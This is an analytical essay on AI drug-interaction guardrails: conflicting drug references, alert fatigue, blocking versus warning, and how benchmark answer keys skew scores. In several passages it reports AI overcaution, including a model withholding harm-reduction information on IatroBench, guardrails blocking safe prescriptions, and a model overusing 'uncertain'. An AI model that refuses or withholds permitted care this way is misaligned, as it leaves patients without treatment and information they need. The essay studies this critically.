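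> Drug references disagree about this combination. Two of the five I checked rate it severe, and three don't list it. There are two possible concerns. Omeprazole raised methadone levels in rats, but I don't know of a study showing this in people. Omeprazole can also lower magnesium, and low magnesium makes methadone more likely to cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Your pharmacist or methadone clinic can tell you whether you need a magnesium test or an electrocardiogram before you start omeprazole. They need to know about any heart problems and all your other medicines. It isn't safe to stop methadone or change your dose on your own. If you faint, have trouble breathing or are very hard to wake, you need emergency help.

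The first answer is accurate and would probably count as a success in the test by Hossain and colleagues. But a patient could reasonably take it as a reason to avoid omeprazole, ignore the warning or stop methadone. The second answer tells the patient what to ask and whom to ask. It also calls the reasons "possible" because the two checkers' actual reasons are unclear. A version for a doctor could leave out the emergency advice and give the patient's latest magnesium level and QT interval.

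The second answer is harder to produce safely because the model needs the grounds for each rating. Many entries don't supply them, and the model may invent them. When Zhang and colleagues told models what type of conflict they faced and how to handle it, the models committed to a conclusion more often, but the share of answers that the abstracts fully supported fell by about 4 percentage points. For common combinations, a builder could have pharmacists write the explanation in advance and let the model add only the patient's details.

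### Responsibility and automatic decisions

One objection is that disclosure makes the user responsible for a problem that the developer should have solved. A patient can't judge whether Epocrates or Micromedex is right, and a company could cite the disagreement to disclaim responsibility after someone is harmed. Clinicians have a similar worry about AI in general. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies that make them are best equipped to evaluate them.

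The objection is convincing against the first sample answer, which leaves the patient to choose between five references. It is weaker against the second, which recommends a safe next step and doesn't require the patient to decide which reference is right. The developer is still responsible for choosing the references, reporting them correctly and deciding which conflicts to mention. Mentioning all of them wouldn't help, because patients on many drugs can have eight or more conflicts each, and few would read that many explanations.

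Disclosing the disagreement also doesn't settle what an autonomous agent should do. A system that renews prescriptions has to renew the omeprazole, refuse it or pass the request to a person, and the patient may not read a message until afterwards. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal as assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. An agent that renews the prescription makes the decision itself, so it acts more independently than a chatbot that explains the conflict over omeprazole and leaves the decision to someone else.

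The builder of such an agent has to choose in advance a default action for each kind of conflict. Declining to act can be unsafe, because a patient whose renewal is refused may run out of medicine. The agent can still disclose the conflict after it acts. If it renews omeprazole for a patient on methadone, it can attach a note to the prescription stating that two of five references rate the combination severe and giving the date and result of the last magnesium test. The pharmacist would then see the conflict before handing over the drug, even if the pharmacy's own software doesn't list the interaction.

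## What false alarms and missed dangers cost

People who want fewer warnings worry that pharmacists might soon stop reading notes about conflicts between drug references if they received one for every conflict. They point to hospitals, where prescribers dismiss most interaction warnings and researchers have struggled to show that the warnings prevent harm. Others want more warnings because they worry about a dangerous combination that no reference flagged, or that the chosen reference left out.

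### How often clinicians dismiss warnings

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combines 16 studies and puts the rate at 90%.

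An override doesn't prove that the alert was a false alarm. The prescriber may accept that the danger is real and plan to monitor the patient, or may have dismissed the alert without reading it. Some researchers have therefore asked pharmacists or doctors to check whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found that the share of interaction-alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies.

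Much of that range probably comes from differences in the reviewers' criteria. Two of the studies used alerts from the same three years, 2009 to 2011, yet reviewers judged 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate in one and 68% in the other. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. But each research team wrote its own criteria, so close agreement within a team is little evidence that another team would reach the same verdict.

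The 68% figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. These practices had already removed many unimportant alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of the rest, which is unusually high. The researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and considered 158 inappropriate. Of those, 28.5% put patients at greater risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, 21.5% of serotonin syndrome and 16.5% of damage to the heart. At the teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of "very severe" alerts, pharmacists advised a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

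### What happens when hospitals add or remove alerts

Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight controlled studies, with 43,413 patients in total, that compared care with and without interaction alerts. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers would change their actions. The odds of the adverse interactions that the alerts targeted were 14% lower, but the plausible range ran from 44% lower to 34% higher. Alerts may therefore have a useful benefit for patients, but these studies don't demonstrate it.

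Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) found more favourable results in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, and patient outcomes improved in 7 of the 10 studies that measured them. However, the review covers prescribing alerts in general, and counting favourable studies gives a small study the same weight as a large one.

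Short lists of dangerous pairs have a better record. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* describes pharmacy alerts for eight critical drug pairs. After the alerts began, pharmacies dispensed these pairs 14.7 times per 10,000 prescriptions, down from 21.3. In a randomised trial, nine Dutch intensive care units switched at different times to a system that warned only about high-risk combinations. Staff then gave 12% fewer of those combinations. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so the switch cut alerts in those five and introduced them in the other four. Neither study measured how often patients came to harm.

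Shortening long lists of alerts has helped less than its supporters hoped. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing alerts for drug interactions that First Databank graded "intermediate" but kept those for interactions graded "severe." *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares orders that produced a single alert in the five months before and after the change.

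| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Alerts accepted | 398 | 175 |
| Acceptance rate | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled, but clinicians cancelled fewer than half as many orders as before. Nobody checked whether the cancellations that no longer happened would have protected patients. The higher rate may not mean that clinicians paid more attention, since they might always have accepted severe alerts more often than intermediate ones.

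Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston provides a cleaner comparison, because researchers there tracked the same grade of alert before and after a cut in alerts. In March 2016 the hospital stopped showing its least severe interaction alerts, which halved the total. Clinicians then accepted 12.7% of the most severe alerts, up from 9.1%. Alert volume does seem to affect attention, but clinicians still dismissed nearly nine in ten of the most severe alerts. The timing and design of the alerts probably mattered more, since the system showed them in a batch at the end of the order and let clinicians dismiss them all with one click.

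### How often listed interactions harm patients

Baysari, Li and colleagues, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, studied five Australian hospitals that were introducing electronic records. Only two of the hospitals switched on interaction alerts. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patient charts and found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) harmed the patient. Alerts made no significant difference to the rate of harm or of clinically relevant interactions.

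At the three hospitals without alerts, pharmacists judged only 27% of the potential interactions relevant to the patient. They most often dismissed an interaction because of the dose, which a check based only on drug names ignores.

*Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm* (Young, Baysari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,144 patients from the same project who had received opioids. Interactions harmed 11 of them, or about 1%, mostly when the opioid was combined with another drug that slows the central nervous system. Alerts cut the odds of a potential opioid interaction by 45% but did not change the odds of a clinically relevant one. Prescribers apparently responded by avoiding combinations that posed little danger to their patients.

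These rates may be too low for an AI system that renews prescriptions. Hospital staff watch patients closely and can treat a problem early, but someone at home may take two interacting drugs for months before anyone measures their potassium or repeats an electrocardiogram.

The Australian results also can't show how much serious harm comes from drug pairs that references omit. Young and colleagues used Stockley's to find the interactions, so they could not count harm from pairs it doesn't list. Other evidence suggests that references already list many of the worst dangers. The commercial databases that Fung and colleagues tested covered nearly all the alerts from the federal high-priority list, and the risk of combining opioids with sedatives is among the best known in medicine. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Melissa Baysari describes a growing number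 of incidents in which the system showed an alert but the clinician missed it among the others. A second reference would not have prevented those incidents. It would have helped with amiodarone and hydroxychloroquine, which Lexicomp failed to flag, but no one has measured how common such cases are.

### Omissions in AI medical advice

Missed dangers seem to do more harm than false alarms in tests of AI systems. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources. The 100 core cases came from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. At least three physicians rated how much a patient would suffer if a system wrongly recommended or omitted each possible action, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system.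 Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

This result doesn't mean AI systems need more interaction warnings, because Wu and colleagues define an omission as leaving out any appropriate action. That could include failing to tell a patient about a dangerous combination, but also withholding a drug the patient needs, as a guardrail does when it blocks a safe prescription. The researchers also scored an imaginary system that never recommended anything, and it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any real system. A guardrail that blocks whenever it is unsure makes an AI system more like the imaginary one.

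The 80% figure is limited because the automatic grader often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it, and because many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. The ratings are also of harm that could follow if a doctor treated the advice as complete, not of harm to actual patients.

Excessive caution can also cause omissions. *IatroBench* (2026) scores answers to clinical questions from 0 to 4 for the harm caused by their omissions. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour safer for someone who won't stop), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts. Four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, but the gap shows that models released around the same time can differ greatly in what they withhold.

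### How the source changes the number of alerts

The choice of reference determines how many false alarms and missed dangers a guardrail will produce. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* tested both sources on a year of prescriptions from the Washington, D.C. area, which contained 35.5 million pairs of drugs that patients took together. Some products contain two ingredients, so the researchers checked 45.2 million pairs of ingredients. They also counted how many of the 360 high-priority pairs each source listed. The last three rows below follow from their figures.

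| Rule | Alerts | High-priority pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| NDF-RT alone | 808,285 | 207 |
| DrugBank alone | 1,170,693 | 211 |
| Warn if either lists the pair | 1,596,145 | 272 |
| Warn if both list the pair | 382,833 | 146 |
| Warn if both list it or it is on the high-priority list | At most 409,505 | 360 |

A system that warns when either source lists a pair produces more than four times as many alerts as one that requires both to list it. It also covers 126 more of the high-priority pairs, but still misses 88. High-priority pairs occurred only 26,672 times in the prescriptions, so they account for less than 2% of that system's alerts.

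The last row suggests a way to catch known dangers with fewer extra alerts. Adding the expert list to the stricter rule covers all 360 pairs and increases alerts by at most 7%. The full coverage is automatic, because the combined rule is tested against the same list that was added to it. The rule could still miss dangers that the experts overlooked.

A single editorial decision can create a large share of the alerts. NDF-RT listed the pair amlodipine and simvastatin, but DrugBank did not. Patients took the two drugs together 76,980 times, which accounts for 18% of the alerts that only NDF-RT would have produced.

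The paper gives 808,285 both as the NDF-RT total and as the number of distinct pairs of products in the prescriptions, so one of the two figures may be a misprint.

### When a warning is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the two kinds of cost. Warn if:

probability of harm × harm avoided > cost of the warning

A warning takes up the clinician's time and can put them off a good treatment. Suppose a clinic would accept up to 400 warnings to prevent one serious bleed from combining an antidepressant like citalopram with a painkiller like ibuprofen. The combination causes an estimated one extra bleed for every 179 high-risk patients, so the clinic should warn about it for that group. Among low-risk patients the estimate is one for every 645, so the clinic should not. A reference that gives the combination the same rating for everybody will be wrong for one of these groups.

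That calculation holds only if clinicians act on every warning. If they heed only one in five, as the override rates suggest, the clinic needs 895 warnings to prevent one bleed among high-risk patients. By its own standard, the clinic should then either stop warning about these patients too or make the warnings harder to ignore.

The rule also treats each warning separately, although one warning can reduce the attention that others get. The following numbers are invented.

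| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 300 |
| Real dangers among them | 10 | 14 |
| Share of alerts that clinicians heed | 50% | 25% |
| Harms prevented | 5 | 3.5 |

The long list contains the ten dangers on the short list and four more. It prevents one harm from the four new dangers, but clinicians miss so many of the original ten that it prevents 2.5 fewer harms from those. A builder who looked only at coverage would choose the long list and leave patients worse off.

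Which list does better depends on how quickly clinicians' attention falls as alerts increase. The long list contains 1.4 times as many dangers, so the short list does better only if clinicians heed its alerts more than 1.4 times as often. In the example they heed them twice as often. After Brigham and Women's halved its interaction alerts, clinicians accepted the most severe alerts about 1.4 times as often, an increase that would make the two lists roughly equal. Cutting two thirds of the alerts, as in the example, might raise acceptance further. The example also assumes that clinicians heed dangerous and harmless alerts equally often. If they can recognise the dangerous ones, a long list does less damage.

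### When the system blocks instead of warning

Nobody can ignore an automatic block, so the argument about attention no longer applies. With the same invented numbers, blocking everything on the short list prevents all 10 harms and stops 90 harmless prescriptions. Blocking everything on the long list prevents 14 harms and stops 286 harmless prescriptions. The 200 extra blocks prevent four more harms but delay or deny 196 harmless treatments, or 49 for each extra harm prevented. The long list is now better only if one harm is worse than 49 delayed or denied treatments.

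A trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 2006 and 2007 shows both effects. Doctors sometimes prescribed the anticoagulant warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. About half of nearly 2,000 clinicians got a "nearly hard stop", which HCPLive describes as an alert they could override only by calling the pharmacy. The others got the usual warning. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the nearly hard stops and 13.5% of the usual warnings.

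The university's review board ended the trial after six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the two drugs. The delays harmed none of them, according to Penn Medicine. The hard-stop group received 194 alerts, so about one in 50 led to such a delay. The interaction was a well-established danger, and the clinicians could still reach a pharmacist. A guardrail that blocks weaker interactions and offers nobody to call would probably delay necessary treatment more often.

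Clinicians often have good reasons to go ahead with a prescription even after properly discussing a drug interaction alert. At a hospital in Hokkaido, Japan, doctors had to ask a pharmacist for a password before they could override an alert. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* reports that they still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, even though they had heard the pharmacist's explanation and could not have clicked through by accident. An automatic block would have refused all of those prescriptions.

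The cost of a block in the decision rule is the harm from delaying or refusing the treatment, which depends on which drug the system stops and whether the patient has an alternative. A patient who can't have ibuprofen may be able to take acetaminophen. Refusing omeprazole to a patient on methadone may lead to a few days of worse heartburn, but refusing methadone to a patient on omeprazole may lead to withdrawal. The same compendium entry would trigger both refusals, since it rates the pair regardless of which drug was prescribed first. A builder could justify holding the omeprazole while never letting the guardrail alone stop the methadone.

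Blocking also changes who is responsible for a mistake. Baysari told Australian Pharmacist that hospitals were reluctant to go without interaction alerts because everyone assumed the alerts worked. Baysari also argued that excessive alerts shift responsibility to the clinician, who is blamed for missing the important one. When a guardrail blocks a prescription by itself, no clinician has made that choice, so the guardrail's builder is responsible for refused treatment as well as missed dangers.

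### What this means for each rule

The union rule is much less appealing once these harms are counted. If clinicians can dismiss the warnings, the extra alerts take up their attention. If the system blocks treatments, a weak entry in any reference can stop one. The rule is more useful for prompting the system to look for more information, such as a recent magnesium result when a patient takes omeprazole with methadone. If the result is normal, the listing has caused almost no disruption.

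Requiring several references to agree reduces false alarms, which matters more for blocks than for warnings, but it can also discard alerts that clinicians want. *Evaluation of Clinical Relevance of Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts Prior to Implementation* (2018) describes an Australian hospital that tested its alerts before switching them on. The hospital's reference, MIMS, produced 147 severe alerts for 78 patients. All four references the researchers consulted rated the interaction severe for only 15 of those alerts. A panel of five doctors and pharmacists then considered 13 alerts alongside the patients' histories and wanted to keep nine, which suggests unanimity is too strict.

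The panel wanted four of those nine alerts to appear only under certain conditions. For example, the alert for enoxaparin with warfarin would appear only when a blood test showed that the patient's blood was already clotting too slowly. Such conditions reduce false alarms without removing the pair from the list, so they help a guardrail whichever rule it uses. They work only if the system has the test result, which an online renewal service may not have.

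A builder using a single reference can adjust the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers by setting different thresholds for warnings and blocks. A severe rating might be enough to warn a doctor, while a block might also require that the drug pair is on an expert list and that the patient can safely wait. Adding the high-priority list would fix the best-known omissions with little downside.

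Escalation delays a prescription instead of refusing it, so it is better than a block when the danger is uncertain and the treatment matters. But if the pharmacist receives too many cases, the attention problem returns. If telling a patient about the conflict leads them to stop methadone, the harm is much the same as if the guardrail had refused the prescription.

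## Measuring a guardrail when the answer key is disputed

A builder who weighs false alarms against missed dangers needs to know how often a guardrail makes each mistake. But both rates depend on the answer key, so a guardrail can score badly just because it follows a different reference from the one the tester used.

The anticoagulant study by Shareef and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be. Of the 107 pairs listed in all three of its databases, Micromedex rates 65 as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. A guardrail that copies Lexicomp perfectly would warn about only those 17 pairs. If the tester uses Micromedex as the answer key, the guardrail can catch at most 17 of the 65 major pairs, so its sensitivity is at most 26%.

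The ratings the study published for individual pairs lower this ceiling slightly. Lexicomp rates spironolactone with valsartan, a blood pressure drug, as major, but Micromedex rates it moderate, so the two databases share at most 16 major pairs. They share at least 11, because all three databases rate ten pairs major, and Lexicomp and Micromedex also both rate apixaban with diltiazem, a heart drug, as major. The same reasoning gives a range for Drugs.com.

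| Answer key | Pairs rated major | Found by a perfect copy of Lexicomp | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicomp | 17 | 17 | 100% |
| Drugs.com | 24 | 11 to 16 | 46–67% |
| Micromedex | 65 | 11 to 16 | 17–25% |

By contrast, a perfect copy of Micromedex scored against Lexicomp would find 65% to 94% of the major pairs, but 49 to 54 of its 65 warnings would count as false alarms.

### The answer keys in recent tests

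*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, on the drug lists of 101 intensive care patients in Turkey. The answer key was UpToDate's interaction checker, which has the same content as Lexicomp's. The researchers asked the model to report only interactions in the two most serious grades, D and X.

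ChatGPT-5 produced 726 warnings. UpToDate gave 80 of them (11%) a grade of D or X, gave 297 a lower grade and listed no interaction for the other 349. The model found 59 of the 84 grade D interactions (70%).

The study's headline sensitivity of 69.8% and specificity of 52.4% compare how often the model and UpToDate chose D rather than X for 84 patients, so they don't measure detection. The study's table also implies that 69.8% is the precision and that the sensitivity is 81.5%. The patient counts are doubtful too, because according to the study, these 84 patients each had at least one D or X interaction in UpToDate, but the median number of UpToDate interactions among all 101 patients was zero. These can't both be true, so the counts of individual warnings are probably a better guide.

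A different answer key could have changed the 11%. Micromedex rates as major many pairs that Lexicomp does not, so it might have supported some of the 646 warnings that UpToDate did not. Ceylan and colleagues call UpToDate a comparator rather than a gold standard, and suggest expert review or agreement among several databases as alternatives. They also cite a study in which a panel of oral surgeons supplied the key for 500 dental cases. In that study, ChatGPT-5 found 98.0% of the D and X interactions, with a specificity of 56.7%. The two studies also used different patients, so the keys may not explain the gap.

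Older chatbot tests are just as hard to compare. *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* (Ong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one study in which four chatbots were 47% to 79% accurate against Micromedex, and another in which Google Bard agreed with Lexicomp hardly more than expected by chance. *The Capability of ChatGPT in Predicting and Explaining Common Drug-Drug Interactions* (Juhi, Pipil and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT identified 39 of 40 interactions taken from published literature, but the list contained only interacting pairs, so a chatbot that called every pair an interaction would have scored 40 out of 40.

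A guardrail tested against the same reference it uses will score well even where that reference is wrong. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built 750 test scenarios with labels from LexiDrug, part of Lexicomp, and had three pharmacists review them. They note that conventional software identifies the interactions in its own database perfectly. A hospital checker that uses Lexicomp should therefore score close to 100% on their test, while one that uses Micromedex would lose points wherever the two references differ, even if Micromedex is right.

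An answer key can also contradict itself. Blotske and colleagues found that DDI-Corpus, a dataset used to train and test models, labels the combination of aspirin and NSAIDs differently depending on the article. It also lists warfarin and Coumadin as unrelated, although Coumadin is a brand of warfarin.

Some developers build their own answer key. For *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 28,781 drug interactions and 6,725 contraindications from medical websites they describe as authoritative. They turned these into 2,443 simulated consultations, using GPT-4's scores to select the most realistic drafts. In each case the model chooses between a drug that doesn't treat the patient's symptoms, one that treats them but is risky for that patient, and one that treats them without that risk. The best of the eight models, DeepSeek-R1, chose correctly in 59% of the contraindication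 cases and 38% of the interaction cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

In RxSafeBench, Zhao and colleagues accept a drug as "safe" if their database does not list the particular conflict that the case is about. A model that rejects this drug because of an interaction missing from the database is marked wrong. Some of the answers behind the low scores may therefore be defensible, though nobody has counted them.

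*MedConsultBench* uses a knowledge base built from drug labels, guidelines and prescription statistics and then refined by clinicians. If a label and a guideline conflict, somebody has to choose between them before the test begins, and a model that follows the rejected source loses points.

| Test | Source of the key | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ceylan and colleagues | UpToDate | Grade B, grade C or no listing |
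| Blotske and colleagues | LexiDrug | No known interaction |
| Zhao and colleagues | Medical websites | The database doesn't list the conflict in the case |
| *MedConsultBench* | Labels, guidelines and prescription statistics | The treatment breaks no rule in the knowledge base |
| Khosravi and colleagues | Drugs.com and DrugBank | None of 17 risks applies |

In all five tests, a gap in the source can turn a dangerous combination into a "safe" answer.

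### How MedGuardBench labels prescriptions

MedGuardBench, the dataset by Khosravi and colleagues, contains 5,001 scenarios. Each combines a prescription for one of 87 common drugs with a 20-field patient profile that includes age, kidney function and current medicines. A prescription counts as unsafe if at least one of 17 risks applies. About 53% of the scenarios are unsafe, and nearly half of those involve a drug interaction.

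Claude wrote both the scenarios and their labels, and was instructed to flag a risk only if it was decisive for that prescription. Automatic checks then tested for inconsistencies, such as a verdict that didn't match the flagged risks. Five medical students reviewed 507 scenarios, about 10% of the total. They first wrote their own labels without seeing Claude's, then reviewed Claude's, and settled disagreements by majority vote with a senior reviewer.

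The students agreed very closely. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.98 for the verdict and averaged 0.84 across the 17 risks. The paper doesn't specify which of the two passes produced these figures. If it was the second, seeing Claude's labels may have raised them.

High agreement shows that people label the scenarios the same way, but not that Drugs.com and DrugBank are right. Two students who looked up omeprazole with methadone would agree if they used the same reference, but Epocrates and Micromedex would lead them to opposite answers. People agree much less when they have to judge the evidence itself, as the test with 14 experts showed.

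Omeprazole and methadone are both among the 87 drugs in MedGuardBench, and the combination could easily receive a "safe" label. Claude was asked for "near-miss" safe cases, including ones where a drug belongs to the same class as an interacting drug but isn't flagged in the documents. Drugs.com rates methadone with esomeprazole as major, but in July 2023 it did not list methadone with omeprazole. If DrugBank didn't flag the pair either, the pair would be a near miss.

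If DrugBank did flag it, the two sources would conflict, and neither the paper nor the published instructions give a rule for resolving such conflicts. Claude's instructions were to begin by listing every interaction in the documents, which may have meant that an interaction counted if either source flagged it. Claude would still have had to decide which rating to accept when the sources rated a pair differently.

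A wrong label can also affect training. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the explanations that the guardrails learned from. Its instructions described the labels as verified truth and told it not to argue against them. So when a source is wrong, the guardrail learns a plausible argument for the wrong answer.

### MedGuardBench results and other data

Khosravi and colleagues kept 11 drugs out of the training and validation data and tested their guardrails on 729 scenarios about those drugs. The most accurate guardrail was an open-weight version of Qwen3-14B trained to write out a check of each risk before giving a verdict. It caught 96.0% of the unsafe prescriptions and flagged 7.2% of the safe ones. Reinforcement learning raised the share caught to 98.9% in two other models, but they flagged 24% and 28% of the safe prescriptions.

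The researchers also tested the guardrails on drug pairs from DDInter and on records from three sets of real patients. For these tests, the paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe cases caught and the share of safe cases passed. The approximate figures below follow from that average and the false alarm rate.

| Test data | Untrained Qwen3-14B: unsafe caught | Untrained: safe flagged | Trained Qwen3-14B: unsafe caught | Trained: safe flagged |
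|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGuardBench | 83% | 15% | 96% | 7% |
| DDInter drug pairs | About 52% | 30% | About 27% | 14% |
| Side-effect reports to the FDA | About 91% | 67% | About 100% | 96% |
| US national health survey | About 92% | 58% | About 97% | 91% |
| Hospital records | About 88% | 58% | Over 99% | 98% |

On the DDInter pairs, the trained guardrail caught about half as many unsafe pairs as the untrained model. The trained models ranged from catching about 1% of the unsafe pairs to catching about 73%. On the real patients' records, the trained guardrail flagged nearly every patient.

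The change of answer key probably explains only part of this. The DDInter test used the same healthy patient for every pair, unlike the varied profiles in training. It also counted moderate interactions as unsafe, while MedGuardBench flags only decisive risks. For the real patients, Khosravi and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the simpler synthetic profiles to treat extra detail as a sign of danger. Fixed rules produced the labels for those patients, and the researchers caution that the actual false alarm rates may be lower.

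A cleaner experiment would keep the 729 scenarios unchanged and relabel the interactions using a second reference, so that any change in the score would come from the answer key.

### Scoring one guardrail in several ways

A tester can rely less on any one reference by scoring the guardrail against several and reporting the range of scores. Shareef and colleagues published ratings from all three databases for 33 drug pairs. For example, a crude guardrail that warns only about pairs containing the anticoagulants apixaban or rivaroxaban would warn about 11 of the 33 pairs.

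| Answer key | Major pairs caught | Other pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Micromedex | 10 of 13 (77%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Lexicomp | 6 of 8 (75%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Drugs.com | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| Only pairs on which all three agree | 5 of 6 (83%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

Sensitivity hardly changes with the answer key, but the false alarm rate ranges from 5% with Micromedex to 20% with Lexicomp. A company could therefore advertise a false alarm rate a quarter as high by publishing only the Micromedex result. The 33 pairs are selected examples, so these percentages illustrate the method but are little evidence of how real guardrails perform.

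The true figure may lie outside the range, because all three references may omit the same dangerous interaction or exaggerate the same harmless one. A careless reference also affects the range as much as a careful one does.

In another design, the tester reports agreed and disputed pairs separately. The last row of the table covers the 24 pairs for which the three databases agree on whether the rating is major. The guardrail missed one agreed danger, the heart drugs digoxin and amiodarone, which is an error whichever database is used as the key. For the other nine pairs, the tester would report only that the guardrail warned about five, without calling those warnings right or wrong.

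Agreed pairs are likely to include the best-known interactions, so a guardrail that has learned only those would look excellent if tested only on agreed pairs. Agreed pairs are also a small part of what a guardrail will encounter. In the full anticoagulant study, 1,036 of the 1,143 pairs were missing from at least one database, so a tester who excluded them would grade the guardrail on less than a tenth of the pairs.

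### Keeping the disagreement in the label

Instead of setting disputed pairs aside, a tester can use the distribution of ratings as the label. For the painkiller diclofenac with rivaroxaban, the ratings are major, moderate and minor, so the label records that one reference in three considers the interaction major. If the guardrail gives a probability *g* that the pair is major, the tester can calculate a penalty for each reference and take the average:

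penalty = (*g* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the reference rates the pair major and 0 otherwise. For diclofenac with rivaroxaban, an answer of 33% has an average penalty of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for an answer of 0% and 0.67 for an answer of 100%. The guardrail scores best when it reports the share of references that rate the pair major.

If a guardrail can only warn or not warn, the tester can count ratings instead of pairs. Across the 33 pairs, the three databases gave 31 major ratings and 68 lower ones. The pairs that the crude guardrail warns about received 23 of the major ratings (74%) and 10 of the lower ones (15%).

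This design is flawed because the share of references that rate a pair as major isn't the probability that the pair will harm someone. If only a specialist reference recognises a real danger, a guardrail that correctly warns of it gets most of the penalty.

### Accepting "uncertain" as a correct answer

An answer key can also include questions where the right answer is that nobody can tell. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this in DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about taking acetaminophen or ibuprofen. Two annotators used official US product labels to mark 74 questions "yes", 114 "no" and 42 "ambiguous". One ambiguous question asks whether someone can take another 500 mg of acetaminophen because the first 500 mg didn't work well enough, but it doesn't give the time of the first dose.

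DoseBench uses the third label for missing information and for questions that need clinical judgement, but not for conflicts between sources. When dosing limits differ, it follows a fixed order of precedence. For example, the product label for Extra Strength Tylenol, which allows 3,000 mg of acetaminophen a day, overrides the general maximum of 4,000 mg.

A tester could extend the idea to drug interactions by making "uncertain" the correct answer for the nine disputed pairs in the anticoagulant example. The crude guardrail never gives that answer, so it would be right on 22 of the 33 pairs, or 67%. A guardrail that escalated disputed pairs to a pharmacist would get credit for doing so.

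The weakness is that a system can avoid mistakes by refusing to decide. A guardrail that answered "uncertain" every time would have no missed dangers and no false alarms in this example, but it would be right about only 9 of the 33 pairs and would send all 33 to the pharmacist. DoseBench provides a real example. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 62.2% of the questions correctly, recognised 69.0% of the ambiguous ones and approved 22.8% of the doses it should have refused. When Kousar and colleagues added a reminder to check the dose, the timing and any missing information, it recognised 95.2% of the ambiguous questions and approved no prohibited doses. But its accuracy fell to 30.9%, slightly worse than answering "yes" to everything.

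When given the official dosing facts, all eight models became more accurate, but six recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions. GPT-5.4-mini's recognition rate fell from 69.0% to 33.3%. A model connected to a drug reference may likewise give a verdict too readily when the patient's record is incomplete. A tester who allows "uncertain" as a response should therefore report how often the guardrail uses it and how often it was the right answer, alongside the missed dangers and false alarms.

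### Using patient outcomes

The most direct answer key would be whether the drugs harmed the patient. This would replace the editors' opinions with evidence about what happened, but harm is rare enough to make the test expensive. In the Australian hospital study, only about 0.5% of potential interactions did so. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a tester needs roughly:

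1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61 harmful interactions

At that rate, pharmacists would have to review more than 11,000 potential interactions to find that many.

Outcomes aren't fully independent of the references either. Researchers who use a reference to find interactions, as in the Australian opioid study, miss any harm from drug pairs the reference omits. Doctors also avoid combinations they know are dangerous, so few injuries from them are recorded, and a guardrail that warns about them could look overcautious.

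Outcome data would be most useful for disputed drug pairs that many patients take. One example is amlodipine with simvastatin, which NDF-RT listed and DrugBank did not. Researchers could compare patients who took both drugs with similar patients who took simvastatin without amlodipine. If the first group had clearly more muscle damage, a known side effect of simvastatin, a tester would have good grounds to count DrugBank's omission as an error.
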